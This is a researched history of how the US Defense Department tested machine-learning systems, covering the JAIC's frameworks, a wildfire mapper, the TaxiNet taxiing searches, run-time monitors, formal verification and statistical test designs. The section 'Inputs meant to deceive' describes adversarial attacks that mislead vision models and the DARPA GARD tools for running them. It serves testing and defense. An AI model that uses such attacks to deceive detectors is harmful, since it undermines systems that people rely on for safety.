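Under "reliability" Pinelis used the engineers' definition, with a probability and a time. If the drone flies for 12 hours and the unit wants a 95 percent chance of a flight without a crash of the detection software, the average time between crashes has to be

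12 / −ln(0.95) = 234 hours

As with the Q-53's aborts, this figure leaves out wrong answers. Testers who use this framework need to record wrong detections, most naturally under functionality, or they may measure only whether the software keeps running.

Engineers can look for the source of errors by replaying the original 10,000 frames through the installed system. If the model is frozen and deterministic, it should produce the same outputs as it did in the harness. If it now detects 820 vehicles instead of 900, the cause must be in the system around the model. Perhaps the radio link compresses the video until small vehicles blur, or the processor falls behind and skips frames. Systems engineers are familiar with such faults and can usually find and fix them without retraining the model.

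Safety was not among the five qualities, though it is one of the three things the "reliable" principle requires testers to examine. Pinelis addressed it later in the process, when considering how systems fail. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by Virginia Tech researchers, divides testing slightly differently, into three stages for the component, its integration and its deployment.

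### Testing how people use it

For the third step, the JAIC worked with Carnegie Mellon University and two national laboratories, Sandia and Pacific Northwest. They organized the framework around a cycle most officers know: observe, orient, decide, act. The Air Force pilot John Boyd devised the cycle to describe how people fight, but it also describes reasonably well how someone uses an alert on a screen.

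Pinelis wrote the requirements as things a user might say. To observe and orient, the user needs "to understand and predict the situation". To decide, the user must be able to choose well where and how to rely on the system. To act, the user must be able to make the system do what they intend. These headings covered several dozen possible problems, including late information, too much or too little trust, inattention when there is little to do, use for jobs the designers never planned, and clumsy handovers between software and operator.

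If the system samples a frame of the remote road every four seconds, 10,000 frames take about 11 hours, and the analyst watching the road receives the 200 alerts at an average of 18 an hour. The analyst might check each one, reject 99 of the 110 false alarms, and wrongly dismiss 9 of the 90 real vehicles.

| | Vehicles found, of 100 | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 110 | 45% |
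| Detector and careful analyst | 81 | 11 | 88% |
| Detector and analyst who accepts everything | 90 | 110 | 45% |

The careful analyst makes a mediocre detector useful but loses nine vehicles. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the reports are for. Testers cannot get these figures from a harness, because they can measure analysts' error rates only by watching analysts work. Those rates may also rise over a shift, since someone who has just dismissed 30 false alarms in a row will probably look less carefully at the next alert.

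A fair trial would need a third group, analysts who search the same video without the detector. If they find 85 vehicles, the careful analyst with the detector has done slightly worse on that count, and the reason to buy the detector would be the hours it saves. The Defense Innovation Unit asked for this comparison in its 2026 announcement, which Military Times quoted, to find out whether people and AI together did better "than either humans or AI alone".

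The testers would also check what the framework calls boundary awareness, or whether users know when the system is outside the conditions it can handle. They could slip an hour of snowy video into the trial and count how many analysts notice that the alerts have become worthless. This takes little effort and tests an assumption behind many approvals, that the people in charge will recognize the system's limits and respect them.

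### Small trials and graceful failure

For the last step, Pinelis proposed "tactical testing", a series of small, frequent trials before the formal initial operational test. Each would stress one part of a mission, and together they would cover different places and threats. For the detector, testers might spend a day on vehicles under trees, another on vehicles under camouflage nets, and a third on a convoy whose drivers know the drone is coming.

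Small trials give early warning of faults. If a fault makes the detector miss one vehicle in 20, a trial with 60 vehicles has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that it misses, and engineers can fix the fault before the next trial. Five such trials use 300 vehicles, enough to show 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence if the same unchanged model detects them all. If engineers alter the model after each trial, only the last 60 vehicles count, and detecting all of them shows only 95 percent reliability at the same confidence. Small trials therefore work well for improving a system but less well for certifying it, so the formal test that Pinelis kept at the end is important.

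She also wanted testers to measure decisions, which she divided into perceptual (what is this?), procedural (how do I do this?) and executive, which set goals. The detector makes only perceptual decisions. If the drone could also choose its own route for a closer look, testers would have to judge the route as well as the label. If it could abandon the road to search a nearby village, they would have to judge whether its commander would have set that goal. Each addition makes a correct answer harder to define, and labeled video is no longer enough to test the system.

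Pinelis wrote "Cannot test for everything" and expected failures of kinds that nobody had thought of, so she wanted systems to fail gracefully. For example, if fog covered the road and the detector stopped finding anything, the system would detect the loss of contrast in the picture, mark the area as unsearched, and prompt the analyst to use radar or wait. Without that warning, the map would stay empty and the analyst would conclude that no vehicles were there.

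Testers can deliberately cover the lens, cut the radio link or feed in old video, then record how long it takes anyone to notice the failure and whether the crew can carry on. This approach requires less knowledge of how the model works internally than verification does. It doesn't help with a detector that reports wrong results with high confidence in clear weather, because nothing signals the failure.

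None of this was binding outside the JAIC. In late 2021 the JAIC and DOT&E were developing a joint roadmap. Pinelis listed seven aims for it, including testing throughout a system's life, shared infrastructure, and a workforce trained in both AI and testing.

### Mapping wildfires

The JAIC had said that it tested all its products, and the best documented of them is a wildfire mapper. In 2018 the JAIC hired CrowdAI to build a model that finds fire in infrared video from a California Air National Guard drone. Until then, analysts had traced the edges of fires by hand, for hours at a time. Firefighters received a new map only once or twice a day, and it was often eight or more hours old, the JAIC wrote in September 2019. The aim was to send them an update every hour, according to FedScoop's *Tests of wildfire-tracking AI are just months away, JAIC says*.

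*FireNet* (Doshi, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) described how the model worked and how well it scored. Some of the researchers worked at CrowdAI, two at the JAIC and one at the Guard. They collected short infrared clips of fires around the country, with about 400,000 frames, of which about 100,000 showed an active fire. Experts from the state fire agency and the Guard agreed on what counted as burning or burnt, and contractors labeled the frames under the experts' supervision. The model, a neural network, then had to label the burning or burnt area in each frame.

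The team had one firm requirement from the system around the model, which was to process more than 15 frames a second on a standard graphics processor. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Version of the model | Frames per second | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 5 | 94 |
| Basic network that also sees its own earlier answers | 3 | 95 |
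| Smaller network | 22 | 86 |
| Smaller network that also sees its own earlier answers | 20 | 92 |

They chose the last version, a small network that was also given its own answers for a few earlier frames. The added input slowed the network by two frames a second but recovered six of the eight points of accuracy it had lost relative to the basic network. The most accurate version was far too slow, but a test harness that ranked models by accuracy alone would have picked it.

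An F1 score of 92 is respectable, but different combinations of precision and recall can produce it. Both could be 92 percent, or everything the model marked could be fire while it missed 15 percent of the burning area, which is a worse error for people near the fire. Like precision, F1 also depends on the mix of frames. Moving the hypothetical vehicle detector to the remote road would lower its F1 from 90 to 60.

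Doshi and colleagues did not explain how they divided the frames between training and testing. The 400,000 frames came from roughly 2,700 clips of 150 frames each, and neighboring frames in a clip are nearly identical. If frames from one clip went into both sets, the model was tested on images nearly identical to some it had trained on. The score is much better evidence of how the model would perform on a new fire if the team kept all frames of each fire in the same set.

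The JAIC planned to begin field tests with the Guard in the fall of 2019. Doshi and colleagues already described the model as "deployed in production" that October, so use and field testing may have overlapped. Neither the JAIC nor CrowdAI gave results from the field tests, such as how far the mapped fire lines were from the real ones. Those results would have been more useful than a better F1 score. Doshi and colleagues wrote that a forest fire can move at up to 7 to 10 miles an hour, so a slightly inaccurate map that is ten minutes old can be far more useful than a perfect one from that morning.

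CrowdAI's *Automated Wildfire Mapping* (2022) records that the Guard and the state fire agency used the system continuously through the 2021 fire season, although Congress had taken disaster response away from the JAIC in 2020. CrowdAI was selling the product, so its account is not neutral. Still, three seasons of use is some evidence of validation in the tester's sense, since fire crews could have used other maps instead.

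### Helicopter engines and maintenance records

The JAIC's logistics projects began with the H-60 helicopter family, which includes the Black Hawk. Carnegie Mellon researchers built a model that estimates the chance of a "hot start", when an engine overheats while starting and then needs maintenance. By July 2020, the Army's 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment was using the estimates to plan repairs and keep doubtful engines off critical or remote missions, according to the JAIC's *Mission Ready*.

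The main difficulty was a shortage of data on engine failures. The regiment maintains its engines so well that nearly all the data came from healthy ones, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021). The researchers compensated partly by building engine physics into their models.

Testing is also hard because failures are rare. Suppose the held-out data contain ten hot starts and the model predicts nine. The measured recall is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 percent to nearly 100. A million records of healthy engines would give a precise false-alarm rate but would not narrow that interval. Testers could wait for more engines to fail or pool data from other units, which would introduce differences in climate and flying style.

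Neither the JAIC nor Carnegie Mellon published a recall rate, a false-alarm rate or a comparison with the regiment's earlier maintenance. In a May 2020 request to industry, the JAIC acknowledged problems with inaccurate and incomplete aircraft records, with moving from historical data to live predictions, and with giving mechanics outputs they could trust, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Wants Better Data For Its Predictive Aircraft Maintenance AI* (2020). The company that took on the work would have to cooperate with Pinelis's test group.

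A second tool, the Work Unit Code Corrector, dealt with the bad records. Mechanics enter a code for the part they worked on and describe the job in their own words, and the two don't always match. The tool uses the description to propose the right code. That December, the JAIC (2020) announced that the tool was "fully operational" with the 160th and had corrected more than 400,000 old entries. The head of the JAIC's logistics work attributed this success to developing, testing and validating the tool inside the working unit. The regiment then used its own budget to pay for versions for two other helicopter types, which suggests that it found the tool useful.

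The JAIC gave no error rate, though one would have been easy to get. If the tool were wrong in 2 percent of cases, it would have put 8,000 false codes into the records. The errors would also affect mechanics' federal credentials and the data for future maintenance models, which both draw on those records. An experienced mechanic could check 299 random corrections in a few days. If all were correct, the regiment could be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of the tool's corrections were correct, which would still allow for as many as 4,000 mistakes.

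## Research on new test and assurance methods, 2018–2022

The JAIC's frameworks did not settle how anyone could justify trusting a learned component in untested conditions. In October 2021 Pinelis listed other organizations' work on that problem. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research by outside teams, was studying systems that learn and the attacks on them. IDA, DOT&E and the Johns Hopkins laboratory were working on sequential test design. IDA was also working on assurance cases, alongside a Pentagon center for statistical test methods and Britain's defense laboratory.

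DARPA's Assured Autonomy program dealt with vehicles that contain learned components. Its stated goal was "continual assurance" (DARPA, *Assured Autonomy*), meaning that engineers assemble provisional evidence of safety during design, then monitor and update it while the system operates. Several teams used a test case from Boeing, an aircraft that steers itself along a runway.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

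Boeing's experimental system, TaxiNet, has a camera on the aircraft's right wing. A neural network uses each picture to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline and the angle at which it is pointing. Hand-written software turns these estimates into a steering command. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, connected TaxiNet to a flight simulator. They wrote a short program that specified ranges for the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. The VerifAI toolkit drew cases from these ranges, ran each for 30 seconds, and measured how close the aircraft came to breaking the requirement. Because some runs began as much as 8 meters off the line, the aircraft had ten seconds to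 reach it. Boeing did not tell the team's Berkeley members which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

In about 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55 percent of the time and left the runway 9 percent of the time. The records showed that TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, and that the aircraft veered off where another runway crossed, about 1,450 meters along. TaxiNet also did badly on clear afternoons, when the picture was bright and sharp. The researchers suspected that the aircraft's own shadow was causing the afternoon problem, which disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. They then reran the failed cases using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the fault was in the network and not in the steering software.

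| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra cases from the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version handled the intersection better but did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Separately, the researchers further trained the 82 percent version with added pictures of the intersection, and its success rate fell to 73 percent. They called a 14 percent failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", and noted that TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

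This is the period's most convincing diagnosis of a learned component's failures. The percentages generalize less well because they depend on the mix of conditions in the researchers' program, in which it rained in a third of the runs and every daylight hour was equally likely. An airport with many dark winter mornings would have a different failure rate. A search that finds no failures also does not prove that there are none.

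### A monitor and a safe alternative

Engineers who use run-time assurance assume that the network will sometimes be wrong. They let the network control the aircraft while it is safe, and add a monitor that switches to a simpler, trusted behavior when the aircraft nears a safety limit.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) described the version that Collins Aerospace built for the taxiing problem. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline without using the network. One uses GPS velocity, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then calculates where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now, and orders it to continue at normal speed, slow down or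 halt. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera's images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when to resume after a temporary stop.

Slowing down helps because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 meters per second, brakes at 2 meters per second squared, and points 10 degrees away from the line. It stops in 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 meters and drifts 4.3 meters sideways. At half the speed, it stops in 6.25 meters and drifts 1.1 meters, so the monitors can trigger a halt later.

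Collins wrote exact specifications for the selector and the contingency manager, then generated the software from them together with a proof that it was correct. To test the whole system, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One, trained only on morning images, had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to taxi it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

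DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) described a live exercise in which related safety software routed a small test aircraft around an obstacle and stopped it when something obscured or corrupted the camera feed. Other teams showed their tools on an Army off-road vehicle and an undersea vehicle that inspected equipment on the seabed. Neither DARPA nor Cofer reported the number of runs, the share of failures the monitors missed, or the share of stops that were unnecessary.

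Those figures matter because the remaining risk is a product:

P(unsafe) = P(network fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the network failed)

Suppose the network would steer the aircraft off the runway in 0.5 percent of runs, as the best version of TaxiNet did in the simulator. If the monitor misses one such failure in 100, the aircraft leaves the runway once in 20,000 runs. But dim light might confuse the network and also hide the painted line from the image-processing monitor. If the monitor then misses one failure in ten, the aircraft leaves the runway once in 2,000 runs. By the zero-failure formula, the monitor would have to catch 299 independent network failures without a miss to show that it catches 99 percent. Testers could collect failures in fewer runs by using a badly trained network, but those failures may not resemble the rarer ones of a good network.

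Cofer asked on one slide whether engineers could define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network itself. Zacharias had a similar concern about monitors. For taxiing they probably can, because GPS provides an independent check on position and stopping is usually safe. A network that distinguishes trucks from tanks in drone video has no comparable independent check.

The program's second phase dealt with avoiding another aircraft, which needed a different backup because an aircraft in flight cannot stop. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a DARPA-funded network that learned by trial and error in a simple simulator to plan a route around one intruder. It succeeded in 98 percent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters, and in most of the failures the two aircraft were already too close at the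 start. Boeing demonstrated the system live on a Cessna Caravan in Washington State in 2021. The researchers considered the failure rate too high for the network to work alone and wanted to add a safety layer.

Collins built a system in which a neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route (Cofer 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Safety software projects both routes forward, compares them with the intruder's likely path, and selects a plan. The team also tested the system with an intentionally defective network.

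Later work has supported run-time assurance better than the other methods. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls it the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems. The precedent for run-time assurance is Auto GCAS, a system without machine learning that takes over from the pilot when a fighter jet is about to hit the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports putting control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a research jet. These are mathematical limits that software can use to adjust a command just enough to keep the aircraft in a safe region.

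Such limits still depend on knowing where the aircraft is. Protection against a network that misjudges position was at an earlier stage of development in 2025. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, published that year, used a simulated wheeled robot in place of an aircraft on a taxiway.

### Proving what a network will do

Researchers use formal analysis to try to rule out failures in advance. It works best on small networks with few inputs. The collision-avoidance network takes eight numbers, such as the two aircraft's speeds and headings, so researchers from Collins and Boeing could examine whole ranges of inputs at once with the verification tool Marabou. According to Cofer's 2023 slides, the network always turned away when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 meters apart. It did not always turn away when an intruder was approaching at the minimum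 distance, which gave engineers a specific fault to fix.

Verification is much harder when a network takes camera images as input, because nobody can specify which of the possible images look like a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues worked around this problem in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), with funding from NASA and the National Science Foundation rather than the Pentagon. They trained a second network, the generator, to produce a tiny runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing other variation. They then connected the generator to a network that controlled taxiing, so that the combined network took four numbers as input instead of 128 pixels.

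The team then divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, software computed the range of steering commands the network could give, then used that range to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. The researchers worked backward from the runway's edges to find the cells from which the aircraft could never leave the runway. These covered nearly all positions with a reasonably small heading error. The team also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway and within 10 degrees of straight would reach the area near the center within 16 seconds.

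The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on simulated images of one 200-meter stretch of runway, so the proof would not cover an intersection a kilometer farther on. The researchers also excluded part of the generator's range because the images it produced there were flawed.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced TaxiNet's camera and network with a table of error rates measured on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was heading straight, for instance, the network chose the correct one of three heading classes 67.5 percent of the time. A model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of events, used these rates to compute the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. This is the probability a tester wants, but the calculation assumes that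 the images are representative and that conditions never change.

The team also added a guard that rejects pictures on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepted 82.1 percent of the images, and accuracy on heading rose from 70 to 76 percent. After a rejection the camera tries again, and after several in a row the system aborts. The model treats each attempt as independent, so the chance of five rejections running is

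0.179⁵ = 0.00018

or about one in 5,400. In fog, however, the fifth picture will look much like the first. The low abort rate that the team computed may therefore be optimistic.

In September 2026, verification of camera-based systems was still "largely open", according to Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. But their method decided all the possible situations in a test problem where a vehicle has to brake in an emergency, while an earlier method had left 38 percent undecided. On a version with color images, it decided more than 80 percent. Each variable in their image generator stands for a physical quantity, such as the lighting, so a reader can tell which conditions a proof covers. The guarantee holds for a real vehicle only to the extent that the generated images are accurate.

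### Inputs meant to deceive

An enemy may deliberately alter the inputs a model receives. DARPA's program on such attacks was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Its teams released open tools that any tester could download. Armory is a test bed that runs attacks against defended models under repeatable conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defenses, and APRICOT is a collection of photographs containing printed patterns that can mislead object detectors.

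A tester uses such tools much like the JAIC's test harness, with an added step that alters the data before the model receives it. Suppose a defended model labels 90 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, 75 percent under a standard attack, and 30 percent under an attack whose designer knew about the defense. The tester should plan around the 30 percent figure, but it is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy under attack, because a better attack may exist. Researchers have repeatedly found that defenses look much stronger before attackers adapt to them, and that protection against one kind of alteration may not work against another.

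The tools let testers compare two models fairly and find weak ones early. They don't show how likely an enemy is to try an attack, or whether the attack would work through a real camera at a realistic distance.

### Turning evidence into an argument

An assurance case, the kind of formal argument that Zacharias recommended, begins with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) uses a measurable claim for taxiing, that the aircraft's true distance from the centerline stays below 2 meters. An engineer might support it with three others:

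- the network's estimates are accurate enough in the approved conditions
- the monitors detect the occasions when they are not
- the aircraft can then stop before it reaches the edge

Simulator runs could support the first claim, trials with bad networks the second, and braking tests the third. Collins used a tool called Resolute to build a machine-checkable case from the system's design and exported it to a second tool that NASA's contractor SGT used.

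Most assurance cases are fixed documents, which suits equipment that does not change. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) worked on a "dynamic" assurance case, in which a numerical measure of confidence in the learned component can also be used during operation, for example to trigger a switch to a backup. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) continued with aircraft taxiing and tied the assurance argument to particular conditions, such as an aircraft moving at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk in low visibility.

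If engineers have 95 percent confidence in each of the three claims but know nothing about how errors in the claims are related, they can justify only 85 percent confidence (1 − 3 × 0.05) in all three together. An assurance case also leaves out any hazard that its writers did not think of. Before Fremont's team ran its search, an argument about TaxiNet could easily have omitted shadows.

IDA studied what evidence should be required before an autonomous system is given more freedom. Its 2016 framework for adaptive systems proposed licensing them based on evidence. Just as a new driver may have to stay off highways at first, an autonomous vehicle could start with a few roads in daylight and be allowed on others as its record grows. By 2021, Pinelis had listed IDA's "Trustworthy Autonomy – System Effectiveness" among the frameworks for working testers, along with assurance cases. These frameworks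 help testers organize evidence and see what is missing, but they don't produce test results.

### Letting results decide the next test

Testers ordinarily fix the number of trials before testing begins. In a sequential design, they use the results so far to decide whether to stop or what to try next.

The simplest kind decides only when to stop. Suppose a failure rate of 1 percent is acceptable and 5 percent is not, and testers want at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong either way. A fixed plan needs 181 trials and allows four failures. The mathematician Abraham Wald devised a sequential alternative during the Second World War. After each trial, testers compute how much better the bad rate explains the results than the good one. With *f* failures and *s* successes the score is

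f × ln(0.05/0.01) + s × ln(0.95/0.99)

Each failure adds 1.609 to the score and each success subtracts 0.041. Testers accept the component when the score falls to −2.944, which is −ln(0.95/0.05), and reject it when the score reaches +2.944.

| Failures so far | Accept at trial | Reject if the latest failure came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 112 | – |
| 2 | 152 | 8 |
| 3 | 192 | 48 |

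On average, a component with a 1 percent failure rate needs roughly 107 trials and one with a 5 percent rate roughly 64, so the saving is large when each trial involves an aircraft and a crew. The testers have to fix the stopping rule beforehand, because the error rates no longer hold if they stop when the results look good. The zero-failure formula's conditions on the trials apply here too.

The other kind of sequential design chooses the next condition to test. VerifAI did this with one of the retrained versions of TaxiNet. After each batch of runs, it shifted toward the conditions that had caused failures. It had not been given the location of the intersection, but after about 1,200 runs it was placing 79 percent of its starts around it, between 1,400 and 1,600 meters along the runway.

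A search like this finds failures quickly but distorts the failure rate. A system that fails in 60 percent of runs starting in that stretch and 10 percent of runs starting elsewhere would fail in 15 percent of runs if starts were spread evenly over 2,000 meters. With VerifAI's concentrated starts, it would fail in about half. Testers can correct for this if they know how often each condition occurs in service and have recorded how the search chose its cases.

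### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing takes a different approach to the huge number of possible conditions. Many faults appear when two or three conditions coincide, so testers choose a small set of runs that includes every such coincidence. TaxiNet's trouble with shadows needed two conditions, an afternoon and a clear sky. The nine runs below include every pair of settings for four conditions:

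| Run | Time | Sky | Starting side | Part of runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Morning | Clear | Left | Start |
| 2 | Morning | Overcast | Center | Middle |
| 3 | Morning | Rain | Right | Intersection |
| 4 | Noon | Clear | Center | Intersection |
| 5 | Noon | Overcast | Right | Start |
| 6 | Noon | Rain | Left | Middle |
| 7 | Afternoon | Clear | Right | Middle |
| 8 | Afternoon | Overcast | Left | Intersection |
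| 9 | Afternoon | Rain | Center | Start |

Testing every combination would take 81 runs. Run 7 covers a clear afternoon, but no run combines a clear afternoon with a start on the left.

The saving grows with the number of conditions. Testing every combination of ten conditions with three settings each would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. The ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine possible combinations of settings, which makes 405 pairs of settings. Each run covers 45 of them, so covering all 405 takes at least nine runs.

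Thirty-eight runs are enough to cover every pair. A run with random settings has a one-in-nine chance of including any given pair, so on average it covers a ninth of the pairs still missing. Some run must do at least as well as the average. The first run leaves 360 pairs, the best second run leaves at most 320, the third at most 284, and so on. Since each run covers a whole number of pairs, none remains after 38 runs. More efficient constructions need fewer than 20.

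*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) built this into a plan for testing groups of learning machines. The Systems Engineering Research Center, a university center that the Pentagon sponsors, funded the work. The paper's example is an imaginary network of satellites that watches shipping and follows suspicious vessels. Testers would first run the controlling algorithm in simulation against many combinations of vessel type, size, origin and location, because simulated runs cost little. They would add runs wherever performance was uncertain or changed sharply. They would then test a whole satellite, with real hardware and simulated inputs, on fewer cases chosen using the earlier results. They would run the fewest tests on the operating network, partly because few people are qualified to control it. The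 team also wanted testing to continue after launch, since the satellites might learn or suffer damage.

Testing every pair of settings does not give a failure probability. In an array of 20 runs for the ten conditions, any three conditions have 27 combinations of settings, so at least seven go untested. Suppose the system fails whenever one particular untested combination occurs, and at no other time. It would pass all 20 runs however common that combination is in use. If each of the three settings is present 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the system fails in 0.9³, or 73 percent, of its uses. If each is present 1 percent of the time, it fails once in a million uses.

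Even the covered pairs of conditions may have only one run each. If a pair makes a model fail on a fifth of its pictures, a run with one picture has an 80 percent chance of missing the problem. Lanus and colleagues also pointed out that testers must already know which conditions matter and must divide continuous ones, such as time of day, into a few settings. A setting such as "afternoon" is crude because shadows move across the picture during those hours.

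The satellite example was hypothetical, and the team wrote that the framework needed to be tried on other cases. Researchers still cite the work, for instance in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). Those citations show continued interest, but judging the method would require measuring how many field failures of learned components a covering array catches and how many it misses. Combinatorial coverage has no record for military AI comparable to the flight demonstrations of run-time assurance.

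### Between the laboratory and the test range

Researchers and company engineers ran the TaxiNet searches, the collision-avoidance flight and the proofs, and no program office used them as tests to decide whether to accept a system. At the end of Assured Autonomy's first phase, its manager, Sandeep Neema, wrote that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. In May 2022 DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) presented the program as outside research that the test office was following. DOT&E also listed GARD as such research.

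Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, including Kristen Alexander of DOT&E, wrote in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) that many methods from machine learning research were inadequate for defense programs because one organization builds the system and another tests it. The contractor may own the training data and decline to share it, and the government may hold secret mission data that it cannot give to the contractor.

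Some of these methods require more access to the model than others. A proof with Marabou requires the network's parameters, and the guard that Păsăreanu's team added to TaxiNet reads the values of individual neurons, but a government tester may not have access to either. VerifAI needs only a working copy of the system and a good simulator. Stopping rules, covering arrays and outside monitors also need no access to the model's internals, but engineers have to design a monitor into the vehicle, so testers would need to ask for it years before the trial.

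The size of the networks was the other obstacle. In 2023 Cofer thought aviation authorities could begin with networks that take a few well-defined numbers as input, or with uses where a failure does little harm. He did not yet expect complex networks, including those that process images, to meet the requirements for critical functions. Boeing nevertheless kept working on camera-guided taxiing. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports demonstrations held with the European aviation regulator to work out what the rules for such a system should require.

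## Recommendations, contracts and reorganization, 2020–2022

A program office with no AI specialists could not run a simulator search or build an assurance case by itself, and the JAIC's test group could not do this for every office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the department's first inventory of its AI work, in April 2021, listed 685 projects, excluding classified ones. Between 2020 and 2022, outside advisers recommended ways to organize testing on that scale. The department hired companies to do some of the testing, planned shared tools and data, and merged the JAIC into a larger office.

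### Advice from outside

In October 2020 the consulting firm WestExec Advisors released a report on how the department should test machine learning. Its authors were Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Obama; Avril Haines, a deputy national security adviser under Obama; and Gabrielle Chefitz of WestExec. They argued that better testing would increase trust in machine learning and so let the department deploy it sooner, according to the launch event's page at CSET, a Georgetown University research center (*Building Trust Through Testing*). Open Philanthropy, the project's philanthropic funder, recommended a $540,000 contract to produce and distribute the report (*WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems*).

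The report made 11 recommendations, according to *T&E for Cybersecurity and Readiness* (2020), an issue of the journal of ITEA, a testers' association. Flournoy and her co-authors wanted a body within the Office of the Secretary of Defense to coordinate TEVV. According to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, they also wanted joint research with industry and universities, and a framework for machine learning that matched testing to risk.

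CSET's *Former National Security Leaders Want DOD to Work More Collaboratively* gives more detail on two of the proposals. The coordinating body would be a team from across the services and the Secretary's offices, reporting to the Deputy Secretary's office. It would mostly do research on testing but also assess particular models. Congress would give the department new budget authority to buy test tools and studies from companies because, according to the paper, existing rules were too inflexible.

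At the launch, Pinelis said that people inside the department feared testing would become a "bottleneck". Flournoy shared the concern and warned that the country could lose its technical advantage if the department did not balance thorough testing against speed. She also said that people must trust AI systems for them to be useful, which is a good reason to test even systems that work. Good testing will delay a system that doesn't work, as it delayed the Q-53 radar, and no reorganization can remove that delay without losing the benefit of testing.

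Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. In a July 2020 memo, the commission recommended an AI testing framework, tools for building new test beds, and the use of partner laboratories (NSCAI, 2020). Its final report, published in March 2021, called for common environments for development, testing and data. In a passage that the National Academies quoted in 2023, the commission also wanted the services to monitor systems as they run and to make testing "a continuous part of requirements specification, development, deployment, training, and maintenance."

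These advisers had ties to one another and to the JAIC. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission and had chaired the Defense Innovation Board when it drafted the ethical principles. *Pentagon tech advisers to deliver recommendations* (Doubleday, 2020) reported that the board was preparing its own recommendations on AI testing in September 2020. JAIC officials gave interviews for the WestExec report, and Pinelis spoke at its launch. So when the JAIC later did something the advisers had recommended, it may have been carrying out its own idea.

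### What the department took up

| Recommendation | Who made it | Position by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A team from across the department to coordinate AI testing | Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz | In part: the JAIC, and then the CDAO, coordinated offices that chose to take part |
| A framework that matches testing to risk | Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz | In part: the JAIC's test steps could be scaled, but each program chose the scale |
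| New budget authority to buy test tools | Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz | By another route: the JAIC used an existing type of purchase agreement |
| Investment in mock attacks | Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz | In part: testers could download attack software and order attack tests |
| Common environments for testing | The commission | Begun |
| Continuous testing, with run-time monitoring | The commission | Mostly still a research topic |

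According to GAO, the JAIC had drafted its test framework by July 2020, so the framework can't have been a response to a report from October. The draft set out a sequence of steps for verifying and validating AI and emphasized security, resilience and robustness. The department had removed the word "robustness" from its "reliable" principle five months earlier.

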